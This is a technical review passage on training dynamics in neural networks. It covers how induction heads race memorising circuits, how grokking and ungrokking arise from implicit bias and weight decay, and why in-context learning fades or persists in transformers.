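Of the two thresholds that Gibson and colleagues found for Markov chains, the lower one, $K_1^*$, lies at about 94 chains and resembles Nguyen and Reddy's. Above it, an induction head forms abruptly before the network can memorise, and the time this takes doesn't depend on the number of chains. (The higher threshold probably has a different cause, a lack of room to store the chains.)

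The induction head starts to form here much as it does in Nguyen and Reddy's task, through a weak statistical pattern that has little to do with the final computation. Averaged over the random chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left. This makes it useful to attend a little to the previous state, which is also the first step of an induction head. Gibson and colleagues removed the pattern by randomly redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence. As their theory predicts, attention to the previous state in a simplified network then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, because it could grow only with help from the other half of the circuit.

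One way to picture the competition is as a gate like the one in Bryan Chan and colleagues' model, which averages the predictions of two circuits. Training shifts weight towards the better predictor, and the gradient that reaches each circuit is proportional to its weight. A circuit with an early lead therefore gets more weight and learns faster than the other. If the gate adjusts quickly enough, a small early lead can decide the outcome even if the losing circuit would have been better in the end. Nguyen and Reddy's model, by contrast, has no gate, and the circuits affect each other only through the errors that remain.

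If the two circuits are racing, changing the speed of either one should move the threshold. Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the speed of each.

To slow the induction head, they cut the gradient on attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. This changed neither the network's capacity nor its outputs for any given weights. They also trained the network ten times longer to allow for the slower learning. The threshold $K_1^*$ roughly doubled.

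To speed up memorising, they added a learned vector for the chain that had produced each sequence to the input of the second MLP. The threshold rose about tenfold.

Both changes favoured memorising and extended the range of $K$ in which it won. Gibson and colleagues also checked that each change affected only the intended circuit. Slowing the induction head did not change the speed of memorising for small $K$, and naming the chain did not change when the induction head formed for large $K$.

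The gradient experiment is clearer evidence, because an explanation based only on capacity predicts no change. Naming the chain had a larger effect, but the result is harder to interpret because the network no longer needs to work out the chain from the sequence. This makes memorising an easier computation as well as speeding up learning.

### How general are the timing laws?

The linear relation between waiting time and input length does not hold for every network. Several groups have calculated how long a two-layer induction head, or a simplified version of one, takes to form.

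*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified two-layer transformer that starts with all its weights at zero. It proves that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is, and finds experimentally that an induction head needs three of them. These three always develop in the same order.

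*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) studies an even simpler problem, in which one attention layer must learn to focus on the single relevant token in a sequence of length $T$. Here too, two quantities grow slowly and help each other until the loss suddenly drops. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the sequence, the plateau before the drop is about $B$ times shorter. The shorter plateau gives a reason why bursty data, with several examples of the query's class in each input, produces ICL so readily.

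| Study | What forms | How the time grows with input length |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | One-layer copying, unlimited item pool | $N$ |
| Gibson and colleagues | Two-layer induction head, loss on the last prediction only | $N / \ln N$ |
| Gibson and colleagues | The same, loss on every prediction | $N / (\ln N)^2$ |
| Muşat and colleagues | Two-layer induction head, weights starting at zero | $N^2$ |
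| Zucchet and colleagues | Focus on one token, simplified layer | $T \ln T$ |
| Zucchet and colleagues | The same, two-layer transformer | $T^{0.8}$ |

The optimizer also matters. Gibson and colleagues' laws apply to plain stochastic gradient descent. When they used AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, and trained on every prediction, the waiting time hardly changed with input length. This rescaling can cancel out the weakness of the early signal, so if the order in which solutions appear depends on that weakness, it could change under another optimizer.

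*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a simple equation combining batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Their formation also depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of neighboring tokens repeat in the text. This suggests that the timing is regular at larger scales too, but the paper does not measure how fast those models memorise, so it does not show how the two speeds compare.

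### Arriving first and staying

The idea of a race between parts of a network predates this work. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed networks that must connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output. Such a network can build a separate pathway for every combination or send them all through a shared one, and either design can reach zero training error. The shared pathway learns faster because every combination trains it, so it comes to dominate. A network trained on about 40% of the combinations also handled the rest correctly, provided its starting weights were small. With large starting weights, it still fitted its training data but failed on new combinations.

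An attention head that copies labels is a shared pathway in much the same sense, because every item trains it. But nothing in Saxe and colleagues' theory later displaces the pathway that wins the race. Fading also doesn't require a race between circuits, because Turnbull and Simon found it in kernel models, which combine fixed features and form no circuits.

Nguyen and Reddy's model explains why the second solution appears so late. After ICL forms, the loss and the signal that trains the MLP are both roughly proportional to $e^{-w}$. At $w = 5$ that signal is about 150 times weaker than it would be without ICL, so memorising continues very slowly. Park and colleagues saw a similar slow takeover on Markov chains. In the memorising phase, but not in the generalising phase before it, they found neurons that encode particular transitions between states.

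However, memorising doesn't weaken the attention term. In the minimal model, $w$ keeps growing at a slowing rate, and the network can still copy labels for new items after the MLP has learned the whole pool. ICL fades in this model only if training also penalises $w$, as Nguyen and Reddy do with weight decay.

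## Can gradient descent favour one solution early and another late?

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and a training method's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias. If this bias changes partway through training, it could displace a solution that the network would otherwise keep. The network can switch from the solution favoured early to the one favoured later while still answering every training example correctly.

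Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that gradient descent favours one solution early and another late in a large class of networks. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises later. But their theorem concerns only the order of the two biases, so it applies whether or not the early solution generalises.

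### Large starting weights and a small penalty

The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. For example, doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms quadruples its output. The proof also needs a smooth activation function, so the theorem does not cover ReLU networks. Training starts from weights $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector at which the network outputs zero and $\alpha$, the initial scale, is large. It minimises the ordinary loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where the weight decay $\lambda$ is small but not zero. Lyu and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

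With such large weights, a very slight turn in their direction changes the outputs enough to fit the data. During this phase the output at time $t$ is approximately

$$f(\theta; x) \approx \left(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\right)^L \langle \nabla f(\bar\theta; x),\, \delta \rangle,$$

where $\delta$ is the small change in direction. The gradient $\nabla f(\bar\theta; x)$ depends on the input and the starting weights, so it stays the same as training goes on. It acts as a fixed list of features, and training only decides how much each feature counts. A network in this state is a kernel predictor.

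Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$. By the time

$$t \approx \frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}$$

the factor has fallen to about 1, and a slight turn no longer fits the data. The network then has to change its features. From here the penalty drives it towards the solution that fits the data with the least weight. In regression this is the solution with the smallest norm. In classification it is the one with the largest margin, meaning the best score on the least secure training example for a given size of weights.

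Lyu and colleagues prove that, for any constant $c$ between 0 and 1 and large enough $\alpha$, the network is still a kernel predictor at time $(1-c)\ln\alpha/\lambda$. At some time before $(1+c)\ln\alpha/\lambda$, it comes close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin or smallest norm, though this point need not be the best one overall. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily small, the switch is short compared with the wait before it.

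With $\alpha = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the formula gives about 4,600 units of time. Halving the weight decay doubles this to 9,200, but raising the initial scale tenfold lengthens it only to 6,900. In ordinary gradient descent, one unit of time takes $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the wait is roughly $\ln\alpha/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 5% of its entries visible. The early solution reproduces those entries and puts zero everywhere else, while the late one recovers the simple pattern behind the table. With $\alpha = 10$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the network fitted the visible entries in about 10 steps and reached the late solution after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, which is reasonably close given that it is meant for large $\alpha$ and $\alpha$ was only 10.

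### One training example and two answers

Their simplest network is a "diagonal" linear one, which multiplies each input coordinate $x_k$ by its own effective weight $w_k$ and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k, \qquad w_k = u_k^2 - v_k^2 .$$

Training adjusts $u_k$ and $v_k$, which all start at $\alpha$, so every effective weight starts at zero. Early on, all the coordinates respond to training at the same rate, and the network reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared effective weights. Weight decay, however, penalises $u_k^2 + v_k^2$. The smallest value this can take for a given effective weight $w_k$ is $|w_k|$, so training later favours the solution with the smallest sum of $|w_k|$, which usually puts all the weight on a few coordinates.

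Take a single training example, $x = (2, 1)$, and require a score of 1 on it.

| | Early solution | Late solution |
|---|---|---|
| Effective weights | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) |
| Score on the training example | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Score on a new input, (1, −3) | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The two solutions fit the example equally well but give different labels to the new input. The late solution is right if only the first coordinate determines the true label. But if the true label is the sign of $2x_1 + x_2$, the early solution is right, and further training makes a correct prediction wrong.

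Lyu and colleagues ran both cases at a larger scale. For grokking, they drew 256 points with 100,000 coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let three coordinates determine the label. Ignoring constants, the early solution needs on the order of 300,000 examples to generalise here, and the late one needs about 100. The network quickly fitted the training set but failed on new points. Much later, its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

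For the reverse case, which they call misgrokking, they drew a random direction and labelled Gaussian points by which side of it they fell on. The points had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and they moved the two groups apart to leave a gap 25 units wide. The gap is wide enough for the early solution to generalise from only 32 training points. But the true direction depends slightly on many coordinates, and later training favours solutions that use only a few, so the model moves away from the true direction. Test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing.

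A solution that generalises perfectly can fade even when the data stay the same, the network has enough capacity, and training accuracy doesn't improve. The theorem proves the change in bias, but the fall in test accuracy is an experimental result, from a network that meets the theorem's conditions.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to transformers. Softmax attention breaks homogeneity, because scaling up the weights that produce match scores sharpens the attention instead of multiplying the output. Training also has to build an induction head, whereas the early solution in the theorem uses features present from the start.

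Large starting weights are not essential. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved a two-phase result for general smooth losses as the weight decay strength $\lambda$ goes to zero. The weights first go where they would have gone without weight decay, to a surface of settings that all fit the data. At times of order $1/\lambda$, they start to drift along this surface towards smaller norm. The result does not require homogeneity, but it excludes classification tasks that a network can solve perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit. The proof also does not cover test error, and whether a smaller norm generalises better depends on the task.

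### Circuit efficiency

A bias towards small weights explains a switch only if we know which solution needs less weight. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) tied this to the amount of training data. The paper defines a circuit's efficiency as the size of the output score, or logit, that it produces for a given weight norm. Larger logits lower the loss even when every answer is already correct, but weight decay penalises the extra weight needed to produce them. Strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one therefore lowers the loss further.

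Varma and colleagues worked this out for circuits that give the same answers on the training data. Circuit $i$ has strength $w_i$, and $P_i$ is the weight norm it needs at strength 1. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \left(w_i^{1/\kappa} P_i\right)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ plays the part of the number of layers. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the best arrangement gives all the strength to the circuit with the smallest $P_i$. If $\kappa$ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to $P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. At $\kappa = 1.2$, a circuit that needs half the norm of its rival ends up eight times as strong.

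A weight penalty is one reason training removes the earlier solution instead of keeping both. Under this penalty, keeping an inefficient circuit at full strength adds more to the loss than shifting that strength to a more efficient circuit, and in deeper networks even a remnant adds too much. The loss does not depend on which circuit generalises. In grokking, the memorising circuit is fast to learn and inefficient, but a general circuit with those properties would fade in the same way.

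A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so the norm it needs grows with the training set. A general circuit already fits the new examples, so its norm doesn't need to grow. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and below that size the memorising circuit needs a smaller norm.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible examples. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to reach the same logits. Networks that had learned the general method needed the same norm at every dataset size. Individual runs varied a lot, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.

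Their more surprising prediction was that networks could lose the general solution if training continued on less data. They trained networks on all 12,769 examples until the networks had the general solution, then continued on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 of the same examples. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. The second stage included no new examples, so interference from new data cannot explain the loss.

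The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to final accuracy, as the theory predicts. Weight decay penalises both circuits equally per unit of squared norm, so changing $\lambda$ does not change their relative efficiency. It should affect only how soon the network switches between them.

The critical size isn't fixed, however, because what a network has already learned affects its final solution. Retrained networks ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy. Comparing efficiencies alone doesn't account for this effect.

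Ungrokking is good evidence that a network can switch from a working general solution to one that needs smaller weights. It differs from fading in that the experimenters changed the dataset.

### Does the switching time follow weight decay?

Both 2023 accounts imply that weaker weight decay delays the switch, and Lyu and colleagues prove that the switch time scales as $1/\lambda$. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) explains this scaling in a linear model. The training data leave some directions in weight space unconstrained, and only weight decay changes the weights along them. Each step removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the weights' component along those directions, so the number of steps needed scales as $1/(\eta\lambda)$. With momentum $\beta$, which carries part of each update over to the next, it scales as $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$.

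*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved bounds on the grokking delay in ridge regression and showed that tuning the training settings can lengthen or remove it. These linear models have fixed features, so a late switch doesn't always require learning new features, although it does in Lyu and colleagues' theorem.

Several groups have since measured the effect of weight decay on modular arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests eight decay strengths with ten runs each. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) follows networks that learn addition and multiplication together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) includes an MLP trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, where the useful range of $\lambda$ is far lower than with AdamW. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) fits a single formula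 to runs across 384 combinations of settings. Under the $1/\lambda$ law, a tenfold increase in decay should make the switch happen ten times sooner.

| Study | Increase in weight decay | Steps to the switch | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | 0.1 to 1.0 | 12,700 to 2,100 | 6.0 times |
| *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (addition) | 0.1 to 1.0 | 97,967 to 13,333 | 7.3 times |
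| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (delay after memorising) | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 220,000 to 25,333 | 8.7 times |
| Kataria | tenfold, from the fitted formula | | 4.4 times |

All four are below ten. In the two-task networks, the shortfall comes from the larger decay values. Raising decay from 0.1 to 0.2 made the switch happen 2.2 times sooner, slightly more than the law predicts, while raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 made it happen only 1.2 times sooner. This would be expected if decay determines the timing only while it is the slowest part of the process, and the theorems do assume small $\lambda$.

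Another reason Kataria's exponent of −0.64 is probably too shallow is that the fit includes only the 297 runs that generalised within 150,000 steps. The excluded runs, which would have taken the longest to generalise, mostly used weak decay.

The law also holds only for a range of penalty strengths. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports that, out of ten runs at each strength, none switched at 0.01 or below, three switched at 2.0, and none switched at 5.0, where the penalty is too strong for the network to learn properly. The runs at 0.01 may have ended too early to show a switch.

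Kataria found that the amount of data mattered more than weight decay. Doubling the share of examples used for training made the switch happen about four times sooner. Data size doesn't appear in $\ln\alpha/\lambda$, but it is central to circuit efficiency, because memorising more examples requires larger weights.

The evidence on initial scale is more limited. Lyu and colleagues delayed the switch in modular addition by raising the initial scale $\alpha$ from 1 to 100, as their theorem predicts. In each of 14 runs by Kataria, the weight norm fell between memorising and generalising, to a median of 42% of its earlier value. The speed of this fall predicted when the switch would come, but the norm at memorisation did not.

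*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, in networks without normalisation layers, the delay grows exponentially with the weight norm over a limited range. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations so that the size of the weights before it no longer sets the size of the output. In networks with layer normalisation, no single norm cleanly controlled the timing, so the prediction about initial scale may be a poor test for transformers.

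A small weight norm early in training does not reliably predict later generalisation either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules by the size of the weights in directions that the training data leave free. Within one rule, more weight decay made these weights smaller, as expected. But some runs that later generalised had larger weights in these directions than some that never did, so no common threshold separated the two groups.

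### Switches without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has some other bias that works in the same direction as weight decay and adds to its effect.

One such bias is that gradient descent on homogeneous classification networks tends towards a large margin even when $\lambda = 0$, though extremely slowly. Lyu and colleagues trained their modular addition network without weight decay, raising the learning rate as the loss fell so that training could continue. Test accuracy climbed from about zero to 100% between times of roughly $10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$. With weight decay, the jump came at around $10^7$ steps. A margin bias alone can't explain a switch within an ordinary run of this kind.

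Noise can produce a faster late bias. Lyu and colleagues also analyse diagonal networks trained without weight decay, but with random noise added to the labels at each step. The network first settles on a solution that fits the data but generalises badly, then drifts to one that generalises after about $1/\eta^2$ steps. Halving the learning rate would therefore quadruple the number of steps before the network generalises, compared with doubling it under the weight-decay law.

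Experiments without weight decay give conflicting results. The two-task networks never switched at $\lambda = 0$, and neither did the comparable runs in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which lasted 15,000 epochs (passes through the training data). *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trains a transformer-scale toy model of about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. In its experiments, 20% of runs generalised at zero decay, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which the delay before generalisation persists without decay, and regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test accuracy.

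Some runs without weight decay may fail to switch solutions because of computer arithmetic. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces these failures to a network scaling up its logits after it already answers every training example correctly. This keeps lowering the loss without changing any answers, but the logits eventually grow so large that rounding errors in the softmax stop learning altogether. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by preventing both the scaling and the rounding errors. If so, a run that fails to switch without decay is weak evidence that the switch depends on a preference for small weights.

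The hardest case for both 2023 accounts is a network that stops generalising while it trains on the same data with no weight decay. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer MLP on a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits for about $10^7$ steps. Test accuracy peaked at around $10^6$ steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking, and also found it in a transformer trained on modular addition. The norm of the MLP's weights was growing even as the network learned to generalise, so a fall in norm explains neither the gain nor the loss of generalisation.

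Prakash and Martin link the collapse to what they call correlation traps. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix should leave its eigenvalues within the range expected for a random matrix, and a trap is an eigenvalue far outside that range. Traps appeared as test accuracy fell, though this doesn't show that they caused the drop. Weight decay reduced the traps and the loss of accuracy, and *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) likewise reports a more severe drop without decay.

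In the 2023 experiments on handwritten characters, in-context learning also faded without weight decay, so a penalty on large weights cannot have removed it. Varma and colleagues guessed that such a penalty would instead preserve in-context learning, which they expected to be the more efficient solution on a large enough dataset.

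## Does weight decay make in-context learning fade or keep it alive?

In 2023, Singh and colleagues repeated their handwritten-character runs with a penalty on large weights, and the results were close to Varma and colleagues' guess. As they raised the penalty, in-context learning (ICL) declined less, and at moderate strengths it did not decline at all for as long as they trained. In-weights learning (IWL) faded instead, with accuracy on its test rising slightly and then falling. Singh and colleagues concluded that the ICL circuit needs a smaller weight norm than the circuit that stores labels.

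In Nguyen and Reddy's model, by contrast, weight decay makes ICL fade. Both groups have experimental support. They penalised different weights, which explains most, but not all, of the conflict.

### Penalising every weight

Circuit efficiency gives a reason to expect a penalty on all the weights to favour ICL, since an induction head uses the same weights for every character. The total training loss also levelled off with the penalty, whereas it kept falling without it. The plateau suggests that the penalised networks had more or less settled on ICL, though very slow fading remains possible given only two seeds per setting and a finite run.

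With weight decay stronger than 0.0001, ICL faded again. Accuracy on the IWL test never rose above zero, so the networks had not replaced ICL with the ability to recall a label without help from the input. Singh and colleagues call these networks over-regularised.

The weight decay strengths in these experiments are hard to compare with those in other studies, because the same strength, such as 0.0001, has quite different effects under different optimizers. Singh and colleagues added the squared weights to the loss and trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient of this penalty along with the task gradient. If the task hardly uses a weight, its gradient comes almost entirely from the penalty, and Adam scales this tiny gradient up to a nearly full-sized step. The penalty has little effect on a weight with large task gradients. AdamW, which several later studies use, also rescales the task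 gradient but applies the decay separately, shrinking every weight by the same fraction at each step.

### Penalising one part at a time

The same paper penalised one group of weights at a time. A penalty on the MLP layers reduced the fading, and so did a penalty on the ResNet, the image-recognition network that turns each drawing into a vector. With a penalty on the attention layers alone, ICL still faded.

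Singh and colleagues explain this with earlier evidence that transformers store facts in their MLP layers. A penalty on those layers makes labels harder to store without penalizing the induction heads. This explains the ResNet result less directly, since the ResNet never receives the labels. But a weaker ResNet might hurt recall more than copying, because a network has to recognise a character to recall its label, while copying only requires noticing that two drawings look alike.

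### How decay on the copying circuit produces fading

Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model adds two scores, one from an MLP that memorises labels and one from an attention term that copies them with strength $w$. Once ICL has formed, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3\, e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}.$$

The quantity $c_3$ is the average of $e^{-\phi}$ over the pool of items, where $\phi$ is the MLP's score for the correct label. It measures how much the MLP still has to learn, and it starts near 1 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. The last term is weight decay of strength $\lambda$, which applies only to $w$ in this derivation.

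Gradient descent then changes $w$ according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c_3\, e^{-w} - \lambda w .$$

The first term is what the network gains from copying more strongly, and the second is the pull of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ only the gain remains, so $w$ keeps growing, ever more slowly. With any decay at all, $w$ settles where the two terms cancel:

$$w\, e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}.$$

This balance point moves down as $c_3$ falls. The table shows the balance point for $\lambda = 0.001$ and the probability that the copying term alone would give to the correct label of a new item.

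| Remaining error of the MLP, $c_3$ | Copying strength, $w$ | Probability of the correct label from copying alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 52% |

Copying fades here because it becomes redundant. As the MLP learns to supply more labels, the training loss depends less on copying, but the penalty on $w$ stays the same. Nguyen and Reddy estimate that ICL ends roughly when $c_3$ has dropped to $\lambda$.

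Accuracy on new items should collapse somewhat earlier than the table suggests, because the MLP also gives new items a score unrelated to their labels. If this score is about as large as the MLP's score on stored items, it exceeds $w$ once $c_3$ falls below about 0.05. The MLP's arbitrary answer then determines the prediction, even though $w$ is still close to 3.

Weaker decay postpones fading for two reasons. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, the MLP must memorise a hundred times more thoroughly before $w$ drops to the same level. It also learns more slowly, because the training signal that reaches it is proportional to $e^{-w}$. Since $w$ starts at 9.3 instead of 5.2, this signal is initially more than 50 times weaker. The MLPs that Nguyen and Reddy trained in isolation pushed $c_3$ below 0.00001, so even decay this weak would eventually remove ICL.

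### Testing the derivation

To see fading in a reasonable number of steps, Nguyen and Reddy set weight decay to 0.001 on the attention term of the minimal model and to $10^{-10}$ on the MLP. Their one-layer transformer also lost ICL in long runs when the decay was heavier on the attention head than on the MLP. They then varied the decay on the attention layer and recorded when accuracy fell back to 90% after reaching 99%. Stronger decay made it fall sooner. Some runs still had ICL when training stopped, while others never acquired it, which the theory predicts when the decay is too strong.

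The relation between the ICL and IWL losses described earlier holds while ICL dominates. After ICL has faded, the theory predicts that it reverses. Suppose the MLP gives every item a score of size $\xi$. For a stored item the score has the correct sign, and the loss is about $e^{-\xi}$. For a new item the sign is wrong half the time, at a cost of about $\xi$, so the average loss is about $\xi/2$. Hence

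$$L_{\text{ICL}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln L_{\text{IWL}} .$$

An IWL loss of 0.01 would correspond to an ICL loss of 2.3, more than three times the loss of a network that gives each label a probability of one half. A network that has lost ICL in this way is confidently wrong about half of all new items. The transformer's measured losses also followed this reversed relation closely.

The match provides little evidence about the role of decay, since $\lambda$ appears in neither formula. The evidence that decay drives the fading in these networks comes from the sweep, where ICL faded sooner under stronger decay.

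### Which circuit pays

Weight decay weakens whichever circuit it applies to, and it can therefore push a network in either direction.

| Study | Weights under the penalty | What happened to ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues (2023) | None | Faded |
| Singh and colleagues (2023) | All, moderate strength | Persisted over the times tested |
| Singh and colleagues (2023) | All, above 0.0001 | Faded, and IWL never appeared |
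| Singh and colleagues (2023) | MLP layers or ResNet only | Faded less |
| Singh and colleagues (2023) | Attention layers only | Faded |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Mostly attention | Faded, sooner with more decay |

The equation for $w$ shows how decay on all the weights could protect ICL. Nguyen and Reddy let the MLP memorise almost without restraint, so $c_3$ can become very small. A penalty on the MLP would limit how large its scores can grow and so keep $c_3$ above some minimum. If that minimum were 0.1, $w$ would never fall below 3.4 in the example above, and copying would continue to work. Whether ICL survives then depends on how much norm each circuit needs, as in the circuit efficiency explanation.

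In larger networks the two circuits are harder to separate. Nguyen and Reddy note that the attention head's output may pass through the MLP before it reaches the answer, in which case a penalty on the MLP slows both solutions. They suggest that this overlap may explain the 2023 observations they call puzzling.

Their equation does not explain the over-regularised runs. If the MLP had stored nothing, $c_3$ would have stayed near 1 and $w$ would have settled at a fixed value, yet ICL rose and then fell. These networks may have used stored associations that the IWL test misses, such as those used in context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which nobody had identified in 2023. The test removes the correct label from the input, so it would not detect CIWL, and the zero score does not rule out stored associations.

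### Fading with no decay at all

The top row of the table is the main difficulty, because in the minimal model ICL fades only if there is at least a little decay on the attention term.

In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that ICL also faded in two-layer networks trained with plain Adam, and they list no weight decay among the training settings. Those networks have no MLP layers, so a penalty on MLP layers would have no effect, and the division between attention that copies and an MLP that remembers does not apply.

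One difference between the tasks might account for this. In the minimal model copying becomes essentially perfect once attention is sharp, because the matching item in the input is an exact copy of the target. In the handwritten-character task the match is a different drawing of the same character, so copying can go wrong. Suppose that it picks the wrong label in a fraction $q$ of the sequences, while the MLP gives the correct label a large score $\xi$. The loss without any decay is then about

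$$e^{-\xi}\left[(1-q)\,e^{-w} + q\,e^{w}\right],$$

which is smallest at

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

When copying gives the wrong label in 1% of sequences, $w$ stops growing at about 2.3. The MLP's score has no such limit, because its stored labels are always right. Eventually the MLP's arbitrary scores on new items outweigh the copied labels, and ICL accuracy falls to chance even though the copying term is still present.

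This goes beyond what Nguyen and Reddy derive, and it assumes that the two scores add in the larger networks as they do in the small one. But it fits the soft-matching conjecture and the 2025 result with identical images. On this view, weight decay and matching errors can each make the drawbacks of copying outweigh its benefits.

Most later work does not help separate the two possibilities because it used a single decay setting. Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.001. At those settings, a weight that receives no gradient loses a millionth of its size per step, so it would still have 37% of its original size after the full million steps. Decay may have helped wear down the unused induction head, but only slowly. They attribute the fading to the lower training loss of memorising, an explanation that does not require decay.

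### Preventing storage instead of penalising it

Weight decay kept ICL alive in the 2023 runs, but those networks acquired little or no IWL. In *Dual Process Learning* (2024), Anand, Lepori and colleagues looked for a way to keep both. They distinguish conditional ICL, which works for tokens seen in training, from structural ICL, which works even when a token's embedding (its learned input vector) is random. The 2023 test measures the conditional kind, because its characters come from the training set and only their labels are new.

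They found structural ICL fading in real language models. They trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the internal vectors of saved BERT checkpoints, then applied it to sentences such as "the dog is happy" with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective. The classifier's accuracy rose early in BERT's training and then dropped to chance. Pythia-1.4B, a text-generating model, showed the same pattern on syllogisms of the form "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are ...". It became nearly perfect when the terms were ordinary letters, but its accuracy with an unfamiliar X peaked and then fell below chance. Random vectors are unlike anything a fully trained model receives, so this could be a loss of robustness to strange inputs more than a switch of strategy. It is still some of the closest evidence of fading at the scale of a language model.

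The controlled experiments used a small task in which a six-layer network had to work out whether a word was a noun or an adjective. The network could infer this from the word's position relative to "is" or store it in the word's embedding. In the main setting, 10% of the words could be either, so using position could give perfect accuracy, while memorization could give at most 95%. Structural ICL faded anyway, even when half the words were ambiguous. This is difficult to explain by final loss alone, because the better strategy on the training data was available throughout. Conditional ICL mostly survived, except on very skewed data.

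Anand and colleagues then raised the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1, which had little or no effect on the fading of structural ICL. This was a fairly mild test. With AdamW and their learning rate of 0.00005, a decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight that gets no gradient by only about a quarter over 60,000 steps, which is roughly how long their slowest networks took to learn the task. The penalty that kept ICL from fading in 2023 acted through Adam and could shrink such weights much faster.

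Resetting the embeddings worked far better. Active forgetting, a method borrowed from work on multilingual models, replaces the embedding matrix with new random values every $k$ steps, here usually 1,000. The network can't keep anything about a word in its embedding for long, so it has to rely on the sentence. Structural ICL then persisted for every data distribution they tried, but the network no longer memorised anything useful about common words.

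Their solution was to reset the embeddings only during the first $N$ steps and then train normally. Networks trained this way recalled common words from memory and inferred rare and unseen ones from context. If $N$ was too small, structural ICL only sometimes survived. A four-layer network gave similar results on a version of the 2022 image-label task that used learned tokens in place of images. With resets every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps, it kept structural ICL and about 90% of the IWL on common tokens.

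A variant also worked on an existing model, GPT-2 large. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, each time giving about 10% of the tokens random embeddings and afterwards restoring the originals. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen term rose from 2% to 93%, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%.

These results agree with the 2023 finding that ICL lasts longer when storing labels is difficult. But as Anand and colleagues acknowledge, the resets also make random embeddings a normal part of training. A network may handle unseen tokens well simply because it was trained on similar ones, and the experiments don't separate this from the effect of removing the stored alternative to ICL.

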